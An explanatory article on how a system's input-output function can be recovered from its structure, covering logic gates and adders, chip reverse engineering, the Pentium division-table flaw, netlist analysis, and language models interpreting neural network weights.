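# How far a system's input-output function can be read from its physical structure

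## Structure, behaviour and function: the basic terms

The structure of a computing system is its parts and the connections between them, described without saying what they are for. Examples are the transistors and wires in a chip, the neurons and synapses in a brain, and the long list of numbers in an artificial neural network. The system's input-output function is the rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives on the inputs it happens to receive, which are only a sample of that function. Engineers usually start with the function, deciding what a circuit should compute before they build it. It is harder to start with a chip, a brain or a file of numbers and work out what it computes from its structure alone.

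In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT trained small networks to play simple video games. In November 2026 they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 numbers that define one of these networks, printed as text, and asked which game the network had learned to play. The prompt, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, included the instruction "Work from the weights. You have no tools". Astra correctly identified the game as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and stated 99% confidence in its answer.

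Astra had a little more than the file, because the prompt also labelled the network's inputs ("agent", "moving objects") and matched each one to a cell of the game's grid. Goedecke (2026) shows in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that, with those labels, three lines of Python turn the first layer of numbers into a heatmap on which a person can spot the paddle. The game's name is also a limited answer, because a person can't work out from it where the network would move the paddle on a particular screen, or whether it plays badly on some screens.

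### Four things that reading a function can mean

The least demanding way to read function from structure is simulation, which means predicting the output for one given input by working through the parts. This requires the complete structure and a rule for each part. Both are available for a neural network, and Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the parameters and layout together determine what the network does on every possible input. Yet simulation explains very little. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that engineers have every parameter of an image classifier and can compute any intermediate value, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the parameters.

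Those engineers lack a description, meaning a short statement that holds for all inputs, such as "the output is the product of the two inputs". It must be short because a complete table of inputs and outputs also holds for all inputs but helps nobody. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe, where three rules give unbeatable play across 255,168 possible games, with Go, where nobody has a compact rule for valuing a position. They suspect that networks trained on a complicated world resemble Go. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computation inside it. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its researchers are guided by the opposite belief, that trained networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. Both views could be right for different tasks.

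A system can also have more than one correct description. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One computes each remainder by repeated subtraction, and the other doesn't specify how to compute it. Every program that implements the subtracting version also implements the less specific one, but not the reverse. Someone who recovers only the less specific version from a machine has still described it correctly, but in less detail.

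Proof requires more than description, because it must show that the description holds on every allowed input, including those nobody has tried. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, 2026) reports that two language models translated a Breakout-playing network into ordinary Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This is very good evidence that the code describes the network correctly, but it doesn't prove that the two would agree in untested states.

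A system's purpose, finally, is what somebody wanted from it and what its inputs and outputs stand for in the world. An experiment in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) separates purpose from the other terms. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 numbers in a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. Claude correctly found that the classifier's last layer splits the ten outputs into a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals). Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. In a single run on the renumbered network, Claude again found the two groups at their new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order. A reader who traced the numbers back to the pixels might have worked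 out what sort of picture drives output 2, but the word "airplane" is in a list of labels outside the network.

### Gates, truth tables and adders

Digital circuits make these distinctions easy to see because their parts are simple. A bit is a quantity with two values, 0 and 1. A chip represents a bit with a voltage that is treated as either low or high, a simplification that is safe under certain conditions on voltage and timing. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output bit is a fixed function of its input bits. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate gives 1 if exactly one is. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

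A truth table lists the output for each combination of inputs. With n input bits it has 2<sup>n</sup> rows, and since the output in each row can be 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> different functions with one output bit. That makes 16 functions of two bits, 256 of three, 65,536 of four, and about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> of six (Mangard, 2022, *Computer Organization and Networks*, lecture course at Graz). Each function has exactly one truth table, but many different circuits compute it.

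The half adder is a basic arithmetic circuit of logic gates that adds two bits. The result can be 0, 1 or 2, so the circuit needs two output bits, a sum and a carry, with the carry worth twice as much as the sum.

| x | y | x + y | carry = x AND y | sum = x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A full adder does the same for three bits, which is necessary for adding long numbers because each column receives a carry from the column to its right. Its sum bit is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and its carry bit is 1 if at least two are. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) states that if each of the three inputs is worth 2<sup>k</sup>, then the sum is worth 2<sup>k</sup> and the carry 2<sup>k+1</sup>, and the total value going in always equals the total value coming out.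 For example, if k = 0 and all three inputs are 1, the sum and carry are both 1, worth 1 + 2 = 3. This rule makes adders convenient to assemble, because a designer can connect many of them without looking inside each one again.

### A multiplier with eight gates

Binary multiplication follows the long multiplication taught in school, except that multiplying by a digit is trivial when the digit is 0 or 1. Take two 2-bit numbers, a = 2a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>0</sub> and b = 2b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>0</sub>. Then

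ab = a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> + 2(a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub>) + 4a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>.

An AND gate computes each of the four products of bits, which are called partial products. A half adder adds the two partial products worth 2. Its carry is worth 4, so a second half adder adds it to a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>, which is also worth 4. The circuit has eight gates in total, four AND gates for the partial products and two in each half adder. The last column of the table traces 3 × 3 through the circuit, with all four input bits equal to 1.

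| Gate | Type | Inputs | Role | Value for 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | AND | a<sub>0</sub>, b<sub>0</sub> | partial product; output bit worth 1 | 1 |
| g2 | AND | a<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>0</sub> | partial product worth 2 | 1 |
| g3 | AND | a<sub>0</sub>, b<sub>1</sub> | partial product worth 2 | 1 |
| g4 | AND | a<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>1</sub> | partial product worth 4 | 1 |
| g5 | XOR | g2, g3 | sum; output bit worth 2 | 0 |
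| g6 | AND | g2, g3 | carry worth 4 | 1 |
| g7 | XOR | g4, g6 | sum; output bit worth 4 | 0 |
| g8 | AND | g4, g6 | carry; output bit worth 8 | 1 |

The output bits, from the largest down, are 1001, and 8 + 1 = 9.

Without the column of roles, the table is a netlist, a bare list of gates and wires. Filling in the values for 3 × 3 is simulation, which needs only the netlist. The equation for ab is a description. A proof is easy at this size because there are only sixteen input pairs to check, but larger multipliers require algebra. The netlist does not establish that the four output wires represent a number, let alone the purpose someone had for that number.

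Gate g8 is redundant. Gate g6 gives 1 only when all four input bits are 1, and in that case g4 also gives 1, so g8 always has the same value as g6. A designer could delete g8, take the top output bit straight from g6, and have a seven-gate circuit with the same function. Gate g8 is there because the design uses two standard half adders, and that regularity makes the circuit easy for a person to read.

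### Why testing does not settle the matter

Suppose the wire for the top output bit is broken and always gives 0. The circuit still multiplies correctly for fifteen of the sixteen input pairs. The exception is 3 × 3, which comes out as 1 instead of 9. A tester who skipped that pair would find no fault in the circuit.

All sixteen pairs can be tested, but a multiplier of realistic size has far too many. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a machine at his university that had a multiplier for 27-bit numbers. He estimated that trying all 2<sup>54</sup> pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware does not help much, because multipliers now handle larger numbers. A multiplier for two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> input pairs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and testing them all at a billion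 billion multiplications a second would take around ten trillion years.

Such a multiplier will be given almost none of these pairs in its working life. Its users still want it to multiply every pair correctly, since they cannot know in advance which few they will need. Testing a sample cannot guarantee this, because it may miss entire classes of awkward cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope is to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and take its structure into account.

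A multiplier's structure is small enough that we can reasonably hope to read its function from it. In the plain design that Liew describes, an n-bit multiplier has n<sup>2</sup> partial products and a grid of full adders to sum them. For 64-bit numbers, that means 4,096 AND gates and a similar number of adders. A computer can go through a list of these parts in an instant, while the full input-output table has 2<sup>128</sup> rows.

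### Neural networks as structures

An artificial neural network is also a structure made of simple parts with fixed rules and connections between them. These parts, called units, are arranged in layers. In a common type, each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes ReLU(Wx + b). W is a table of numbers that sets how strongly each input counts towards each unit, b adds a constant to each unit, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The entries of W and b are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input after training. The units' values for a particular input are the network's activations.

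Two such layers can implement a half adder. For input bits x and y, the first layer computes h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x + y) and h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x + y − 1). The second computes the sum as ReLU(h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub>) and the carry as ReLU(h<sub>2</sub>). With x = y = 1, h<sub>1</sub> = 2 and h<sub>2</sub> = 1, so the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, as required. One could write the whole eight-gate multiplier as a network in this way. Unlike a gate, though, the network also accepts x = y = 0.5, for which it returns a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. The truth table doesn't cover these inputs, so it can't be used to check whether that output is right.

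Hardly anyone chooses weights by hand like this. People choose the architecture (the number of units, their arrangement and the rule each one follows), and this defines a whole family of networks that differ only in their weights, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Training then searches the family for a member that does well on example data. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The usual search method, gradient descent, computes for each weight w how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

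w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this for all the weights, many times over. The division of labour is plain in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026): an engineer picks the architecture, the data or reward and the loss, and a numerical optimiser sets every weight.

Here too, different structures can have the same function. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not the function. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark for language models that read and edit weights, uses such reorderings so that a model cannot pass by remembering the positions of weights in a familiar file.

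### Designed, evolved and learned systems

How well a structure can be read depends greatly on how it came about. The designer of a system starts from a specification, a statement of what the system should compute, and picks parts to meet it, usually standard ones such as the half adder. An evolved system comes from random variation in parts and connections, and selection of the variants that perform better. Selection acts on what the whole system does, so the individual parts need not have functions that a person could name. In a learned system, an optimiser or a learning rule adjusts a given structure in response to examples.

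Real systems mix these origins. Evolution shaped the brain's general plan and learning adjusts its connections. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the learned part is the least likely to have a short description. They compare the brain to artificial networks, where fewer than a hundred lines of code that people understand can define an object recogniser that ends up with millions of weights.

A neural network can also be designed, which allows an almost direct comparison between designed and trained systems. Goworek and colleagues had a Breakout network translated into Python. Astra had written the network's weights from a strategy, in a single reply and without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and some are as large as 1,000, so its units behave like switches. An ordinarily trained network of the same shape has almost no zero weights, a median weight of 0.08 and no weight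 as large as 9. In the written network, both translating models identified two units that track the ball's direction and four that predict where it will land. They found no connections from the bricks. The translation worked even when the models had no information about the game.

Models recovered much less from trained networks than from the written one. Goworek and colleagues trained some networks on games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player strikes a mole by choosing to do nothing. From the weights, Astra recovered the nine holes in their three-by-three grid and named the game in all three runs, but it got the rules wrong, inferring that the player collected moles by stepping on them. Some of the gap may arise because the models that translated the written network could analyse its weights with Python, while Astra had to read the trained networks without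 tools.

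## From silicon to logic gates

In the netlist of the eight-gate multiplier, every wire carries a 0 or a 1, but in a real chip the voltages and the currents through the transistors vary continuously. Anyone who recovers a netlist from a chip therefore relies on the chip's designers, who designed its circuits so that a list of gates would describe their behavior correctly.

### How a continuous device comes to act as a switch

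The voltage at a transistor's control terminal determines how much current can flow between two other terminals. MIT OpenCourseWare's *CMOS Technology* (2017), part of an undergraduate course on computer hardware, plots these currents for the type of transistor that most digital chips use. In an n-channel transistor, almost no current flows until the control voltage passes a threshold of about half a volt. Above the threshold, the current grows smoothly with the control voltage. It also grows with the voltage across the transistor, proportionally at first, and then levels off. A p-channel transistor instead conducts when its control voltage is low.

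An inverter, the circuit for a NOT gate, has an n-channel transistor connecting its output to ground and a p-channel transistor connecting its output to the supply voltage. The input controls both. A low input turns on only the p-channel transistor, so the output rises to the supply voltage, and a high input turns on only the n-channel transistor, so the output falls to zero. For inputs near the middle of the range, both transistors conduct, and a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. The ratio of the output change to the input change is called the gain. High gain in the middle of the range drives the output towards either the supply voltage or zero.

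MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) describes an analog system that encodes the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 V, then passes that voltage through a chain of blocks that copy or invert it. Each block adds a small error. Later blocks cannot correct the error, because a slightly wrong voltage is also the right voltage for a slightly different picture. The errors add up along the chain, and the picture comes out blurred.

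Digital circuits avoid this by using only two ranges of voltage, with a gap between them. In the course's worked example, an inverter must output at most 0.5 V for a 0 and at least 3.5 V for a 1, but it must treat any input up to 1 V as a 0 and any input from 3 V upwards as a 1. The half-volt differences between the output and input limits are called noise margins. If a gate outputs 0.5 V and interference on the wire adds 0.3 V, the next inverter receives 0.8 V, which still counts as a 0. That inverter still outputs at least 3.5 V, so the interference does not affect later gates.

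The same voltages make gain necessary. As the input rises 2 V, from 1 V to 3 V, the output must fall by at least 3 V, from 3.5 V or more to 0.5 V or less. The average slope must therefore have a magnitude of at least 1.5, which no circuit made only of resistors and capacitors can achieve.

For inputs between 1 and 3 V, the inverter may output any voltage. The half adder built from neural-network units had a similar gap at inputs of 0.5. A chip's designer can make sure such values never matter, but intermediate values are part of a trained network's normal operation.

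### Waiting for the voltages to settle

Gates take time to respond. After an input changes, wires pass through the forbidden range, and some carry wrong values until slower signals arrive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains the usual remedy, a clock signal that rises and falls at a steady rate. Registers, which are small memories, copy their inputs at each rise and hold them until the next. The input to a register must be steady for a short time before the rise (the setup time) and a short time after it (the hold time). For every path from one register through some gates to another, this gives two conditions:

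clock period ≥ longest register delay + longest gate delay + setup time

shortest register delay + shortest gate delay ≥ hold time

The setup-time constraint ensures that the slowest signal reaches a register early enough. The hold-time constraint prevents a fast new signal from overwriting the old one while the register is still copying it. A register stores its bit in a loop of gates with two stable states and a balance point between them. If the input changes at the wrong moment, the register can stay near that point for a while, holding neither a 0 nor a 1.

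If both conditions hold, a reader can ignore everything that happens between clock rises. The chip then moves in steps, and at each step the new contents of the registers are a Boolean function of the old contents and the inputs.

### The rules behind the Boolean description

The MIT course teaches a set of rules that together make the description true of the physical object.

| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
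|---|---|
| n-channel transistors connect outputs only to ground, p-channel transistors only to the supply | Weak output voltages use up the noise margins |
| In each gate, exactly one of the two connections conducts once the inputs settle | A short circuit, or a wire that floats and keeps its old charge |
| Outputs meet stricter voltage limits than inputs | Noise turns a valid bit into an invalid one |
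| Each gate input has exactly one source | Two gates push the same wire towards different voltages |
| No loops of gates outside the registers | An output depends on past inputs as well as present ones |
| Every path meets both clock conditions | A register copies a signal that is still changing |

A reader can work out a circuit's function from its netlist if the circuit follows the rules about sources and loops. Starting at the inputs, the reader can always find a next gate whose inputs are already known, as in the calculation of 3 × 3. From the outside, such a circuit behaves like one large gate with a truth table, whatever its size.

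A chip can make errors that its netlist doesn't show. Ken Shirriff, who works out the circuits of old processors from microscope photographs, gives an example in *Intel's $475 million error*. Some early Intel 386 processors made mistakes when multiplying 32-bit numbers, but only at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency, because the layout left too little electrical margin for the worst case. A netlist of such a chip would presumably show a correct multiplier.

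Designers follow these rules, or depart from them carefully, so that they can reason about gates. Evolving a circuit doesn't require this reasoning, and evolved circuits can break the rules and still work.

### From a packaged chip to a netlist

Recovering a netlist destroys the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, 87 of them about chips, and divides the work into five stages.

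The first step is preparing the chip. Most packages are plastic, and acid dissolves them. Analysts often cut one copy of the chip in half to see how thick its layers are and what they are made of. They then take another copy and remove its layers one at a time by chemical etching, polishing or an ion beam. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below.

A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer, with a detector suited to that layer. Detecting electrons that bounce back from the sample gives good contrast between metal and insulation, while detecting electrons knocked out of its surface shows the fine relief of the transistors. One image covers only a small area, so the microscope takes a grid of overlapping images. In the third stage, software stitches the images together by matching the overlaps, then aligns the layers so that each vertical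 connection, called a via, meets the right wire above and below.

Next, software labels the shapes as wires, vias and parts of transistors. Chip designers make this much easier by using standard cells, which are layouts for common gates that they place repeatedly. An analyst who works out one cell can search the images for every copy of it. If the library of cells is unknown, software can look for repeated patterns or identify a gate from its transistors. For example, two n-channel transistors in series to ground and two p-channel transistors in parallel to the supply make a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. The final stage is to follow the wires and vias from cell to cell and record the netlist.

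Academic work on this process lags well behind manufacturing. Chip generations are named by nominal sizes in nanometres, and Karadağ and colleagues found that papers mostly cover 180 nm to 28 nm, generations that appeared between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that came into production around 2012, and none covers the gate-all-around transistors that followed around 2022. Another 39 papers on chips do not specify the generation. Government agencies and specialised companies also do this work, and the best equipment costs millions of dollars, so published research may understate what is possible.

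Every stage introduces errors. Dust hides features, and uneven milling leaves residue in some places and removes part of the layer in others. Residue also collects electric charge under the microscope, which distorts the image. Thin wires that run close together can appear to merge. Yet most labelling software is designed for clean images. A model trained on one chip also often does badly on the next because the shapes and image quality differ.

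Even a low error rate can give the wrong function, because a chip may have billions of transistors. Software that labels a million connections with 99.99% accuracy still gets a hundred wrong, and one broken wire made the eight-gate multiplier fail on 3 × 3. The usual scores count correctly labelled pixels, so they barely change when a gap a few pixels wide cuts a wire. Karadağ and colleagues recommend a score that counts electrically significant differences, but few researchers use it.

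They conclude that fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic and that people will have to correct the results by hand. A perfect netlist also requires several copies of the same chip, since a mistake in preparation can't be undone. Software can use the design rules to find some reading errors in the netlist without going back to the images. For example, a gate input with no source, or with two, is probably a misreading. But this check would miss a mistake that produces another legal circuit.

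### What the Pentium's division table contained

In 1994, the mathematics professor Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave a wrong answer for 1/824633702441. Shirriff later examined a faulty and a corrected Pentium under a microscope and identified the cause of the error from the silicon.

The Pentium divides in base 4, one digit of the quotient at a time. Let d be the divisor and p the part of the number still to be divided. Each step chooses a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and computes

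p ← 4(p − qd).

A negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large, just as 29 can be written as 3 × 10 − 1. Each q therefore needs to be only roughly right, and a table with 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, entries can supply it from seven bits of p and four bits of d.

The method tolerates only small errors in choosing a digit, because p/d must stay between −8/3 and 8/3. If p/d is 2.6, the table should give 2, and the next ratio is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the table gives 0 instead, the next ratio is 10.4, and no available digit can bring it back into range.

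The chip stores this table's 2,048 entries in just 112 rows of a programmable logic array (PLA), which consists of two grids of wires with transistors at some of the crossings. In the first grid, vertical lines carry the eleven input bits and their opposites, and each row checks only the lines where it has a transistor. The first row has nine transistors, which fix all seven bits of p and two of the four bits of d. The other two bits can be anything, so the row covers four entries of the table. Another row covers 64. The second grid determines whether a matching row gives a 1 or a 2, and the digit takes its sign from p. Any entry that no row covers is 0.

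Table entries don't correspond to particular spots on the chip, so Shirriff could not just look for a gap. He recorded the whole pattern of transistors, turned each row into an equation and calculated the full table. In the faulty chip, 16 entries that should be 2 are 0. Five of them cause wrong answers, and the Pentium's divisions never reach the other eleven.

All 16 lie along the upper edge of the region of 2s. To save time, the Pentium's divider uses the table before it has fully added up p, so it may read the cell one below the correct one, a difference of 1/8 in p. The designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8 to allow for this, but the top boundary had to stay where it was. In the faulty table, the top edge follows the lowered line as closely as the cells allow. Shirriff concludes that Intel used the wrong mathematical bound.

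Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), instead attributes the fault to a script that left out a few entries while loading the finished table into the PLA. The photographs show what the table contains, but not how it came to be that way. Still, a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the entries that a wrongly lowered boundary removes. Shirriff suspects that the "script" was really the program that generated the table, which would make Intel's statement misleading but technically true.

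In 1994 the engineer Tim Coe worked backwards from a list of failed divisions to infer the base-4 method and the unfinished additions. He built a simulation that matched the Pentium's behaviour and identified the table entries that had to be wrong. But he could not have found the eleven harmless entries by any amount of testing, because they never affect an output.

Even the five harmful entries cause errors in only about one in 9 billion random divisions. Edelman (1997) gives a new proof that an error can occur only if the divisor has six consecutive ones in positions 5 to 10, and other conditions must also hold. The Pentium has a built-in circuit that checks the table's contents, but it could not catch the fault because it compared them with the values Intel intended, which were wrong.

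Shirriff found that the corrected PLA has hundreds fewer transistors than the flawed one, although newspapers reported that Intel fixed the flaw by adding transistors. Intel had filled all the unused entries next to the 2s with 2s. This removed the jagged edge that had taken up so many rows, and the new table needs only 74 rows.

The adder that prepares the table's input is built for eight bits, but Shirriff's simulation reproduces the bug with seven bits, as in Coe's analysis, but not with eight. The lowest input bits may be wired to 0, but he had not traced the circuitry that feeds them.

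### A circuit that multiplies by three

Shirriff also found a large circuit in the Pentium that only multiplies by three, described in *The Pentium contains a complicated circuit to multiply by three* (2025). It is part of the multiplier for 64-bit numbers. Plain binary multiplication produces one row of partial products for each bit of the second number, so there are 64 rows to add. The Pentium takes the bits of that number three at a time, as base-8 digits, so it has only 22 rows to add.

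The drawback is that each row is now the first number, x, multiplied by a digit from 0 to 7. Multiplying by 2 or 4 only requires running the wires one or two places to the left. For 5, 6 and 7, the Pentium subtracts 3x, 2x or x and adds 1 to the next digit, which is worth eight times as much. For example, 15 in base 8 has the digits 1 and 7. The circuit treats them as 2 and −1, since 2 × 8 − 1 is also 15. This method does not work for 3, which equals 4 − 1, because the next digit is worth 8, not 4. Each row would need its own adder to compute 3x, so it takes less circuitry to compute 3x once and send it to every row that needs it.

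The wiring shows that the circuit computes 3x. Each input line splits in two and enters an adder at neighbouring positions, so the adder receives x and 2x. A chain of full adders could produce the same result with a much simpler layout, but it could be slow because a carry might have to pass through every column. That delay matters because the rest of the multiplication can't begin until 3x is ready.

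Much of the circuit therefore exists to find the carries early. For bits A<sub>n</sub> and B<sub>n</sub> in column n, it computes

G<sub>n</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> AND B<sub>n</sub> and P<sub>n</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> OR B<sub>n</sub>.

G<sub>n</sub> means that column n produces a carry by itself, and P<sub>n</sub> that it passes on a carry it receives. The carry into column 2 is then G<sub>1</sub> OR (P<sub>1</sub> AND G<sub>0</sub>), which the circuit can calculate without waiting for any sums. The circuit combines these signals over longer and longer runs of columns. It is divided into eight-bit blocks, most of which calculate two sums, one for each possible incoming carry, and select the correct one when the carry arrives.

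The circuit uses about 9,000 transistors, slightly more than an entire Z80 processor from 1976. Its function is fully described by saying that it multiplies its input by three, but that explains very little of what is on the silicon, because most of the layout is there for speed. Shirriff could explain the rest because he knew the textbook designs for fast adders. The carry circuitry looks chaotic in the photographs because each bit needs different logic. Finding such a unit in an unlabelled netlist is a separate problem.

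Even a sharp and complete set of images may not show differences in doping, the process of adding impurities to silicon to control how it conducts. These differences can change how a transistor works without changing its visible shape.

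## From a list of gates to adders, registers and algorithms

Even a perfect netlist of a chip is very hard to understand. It records which output feeds which input for every gate, but it does not mark where an adder begins or which sixteen wires together carry one number.

Designers usually write code in a language such as Verilog rather than choosing gates themselves. Most of this code is written at the register-transfer level (RTL), where each line gives the new contents of a register in terms of old contents and inputs. One line can add two 32-bit numbers. A synthesis program then turns the code into gates, and most of the work on an unlabelled netlist is reversing that step.

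Karadağ and colleagues, whose review includes 77 papers on netlist analysis, divide the process into four steps. An analyst partitions the gates into groups, identifies what each group computes, recovers the algorithm the groups carry out together, and interprets that algorithm in context. The early steps rely on regularities in how designers and their synthesis programs build circuits.

### What synthesis removes

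In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) analysed a chip from an iPhone. They had to reconstruct the division into modules, the grouping of bits into numbers and the order of the bits within each number, all of which synthesis had removed. Synthesis had also optimised the logic, so two operations that looked alike in the designer's code could look very different as gates.

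The eight-gate multiplier shows how optimisation erases the boundary of a module. It contains two half adders, one made of g5 and g6 and the other of g7 and g8. Because g6 is 1 only when g4 is 1, g8 always equals g6, so an optimiser can delete g8 and take the top output bit from g6. It can also replace g7, which computes g4 XOR g6, with the simpler g4 AND NOT g6. The circuit still multiplies correctly, but an analyst who searches it for half adders will find only one. Gate g6 now supplies both the carry of that half adder and the top bit of the product, which came from different half adders in the original design.

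Synthesis programs do this throughout a chip. They also duplicate gates that have to drive many others and insert buffers, which copy a signal for electrical reasons and compute nothing. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013) removed buffers, delays and paired inverters from one large chip's 375,090 logic elements, leaving 168,730.

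### Clues to the original groups

Programs that partition a netlist look for traces of the design that survive synthesis. The table lists the most common clues and another that helps order the bits of a number.

| Assumption about the design | What the program looks for | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Modules exchange few signals | Groups of gates with dense connections inside and few outside | The optimiser has merged logic across a boundary |
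| Every bit of a number goes through the same operation | One-bit registers with similar logic in front of them | The lowest and highest bits have simpler logic than the rest |
| All bits of a register load together | One-bit registers that share a control wire | Two separate numbers share the same control wire |
| A control unit's next state depends on its present state | Loops that run through a few registers | Data also flows in loops, so one loop takes in most of the chip |
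| Low-order input bits affect more output bits than high-order ones | The number of outputs that each input can change | The operation has no carries, as when a circuit ANDs two numbers bit by bit |

Physical placement is another clue if the analyst has the layout, because design software tends to put related gates close together to keep wires short.

Control logic, which decides what operation the chip performs next, is the hardest part to separate. The logic for each bit of a number looks much like the logic for neighbouring bits, so some programs treat registers with dissimilar logic as control. Others search for the loops described in the table. Klix and colleagues found that one loop structure in the iPhone chip contained more than 5,000 gates, almost the whole netlist.

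### Three wires that reveal a full adder

A program can compare the function computed by a group of gates, or even by a single gate and its neighbours, with a library of known functions. Subramanyan and colleagues do this without relying on how the gates are arranged. For each gate, their program lists the sets of up to six wires whose values together determine the gate's output. A gate has 15 to 35 such sets on average. The program works out the gate's truth table for each set and looks it up in the library, ignoring the order of the inputs.

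Suppose a netlist contains these five gates.

| Output wire | Gate | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | XOR | p, q |
| w2 | XOR | w1, r |
| w3 | AND | p, q |
| w4 | AND | w1, r |
| w5 | OR | w3, w4 |

Working through all eight combinations of p, q and r shows that w2 and w5 depend only on how many of these three wires are one.

| Ones among p, q and r | w2 | w5 | 2 × w5 + w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
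| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Wire w2 is the XOR of p, q and r, and w5 is their majority. These are the sum and carry of a full adder, and the last column shows that the two bits together count the ones. The majority function is stronger evidence of an adder than the XOR, because an XOR of three wires could also belong to a parity check, which tests whether the number of ones is odd. The search would still find the carry if a designer had built it as (p AND q) OR (q AND r) OR (p AND r), because the truth table is the same.

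The same gates can also correctly be read as two half adders. The first adds p and q, with sum w1 and carry w3, and the second adds w1 and r, with sum w2 and carry w4. Overlaps like this are common, and in large circuits they can produce tens of thousands of candidate modules. Subramanyan and colleagues choose the set of non-overlapping modules that covers the most gates. Here that set is the full adder alone, because it covers all five gates and the two half adders cover four.

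If the carry of one full adder is an input of another, the two are probably neighbouring columns of a larger adder. The program followed such chains and found 37 adders and subtractors in a processor's floating-point unit. Modules whose function changes need a more elaborate search. For example, the arithmetic unit of an 8051 processor can add, subtract, rotate or negate, depending on a few control wires. The program uses a solver to check whether some setting of those wires makes the unit behave as an adder for every pair of numbers, then repeats the check for other operations.

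In eight test designs, these methods assigned 45% to 93% of the gates to a recognised module. For the large chip, the figure was 68% after simplification. Coverage was highest in designs with wide, repetitive arithmetic and lowest in small ones with a lot of irregular control logic. Even when coverage is high, an analyst may still know little about how the modules work together. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) reports that newer methods increasingly use graph theory and machine learning. Many of these learn to recognise modules from labelled examples, so they too depend on designers reusing familiar circuits.

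### The grid inside c6288

Researchers have long tested design software on the ISCAS-85 benchmarks, a set of netlists that lacked high-level descriptions. In 1999 Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes, engineers at the University of Michigan, reported how they had recovered those descriptions. Their models, published as *ISCAS High-Level Models*, divide each netlist into standard blocks and give each block's function. Their method relied heavily on repetition, since identical groups of gates usually do the same job.

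The benchmark c6288 has 2,406 gates, 32 inputs and 32 outputs. *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier* notes that its function, multiplying two 16-bit numbers, was already known. Reverse engineering revealed its structure, a 15 × 16 grid of 240 full and half adders. The grid matches the ordinary method of multiplication, in which adding 16 rows of partial products takes 15 additions. Excluding the 256 AND gates that form the partial products, the circuit has about nine gates per adder.

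To check that such a circuit multiplies, an analyst must know which input wires belong to which number and in what order. CSPLib, a collection of test problems for constraint-solving software, gives 0100100000010001 and 0001000110100000 as a sample input for c6288. With the lowest bit first, these are 34,834 and 1,416, and the circuit outputs their product, 49,324,944. With the highest bit first, the same inputs are 18,449 and 4,512, and the output is 163,909,440, about twice the correct product, so an analyst who had the order backwards would wrongly conclude that c6288 is not a multiplier.

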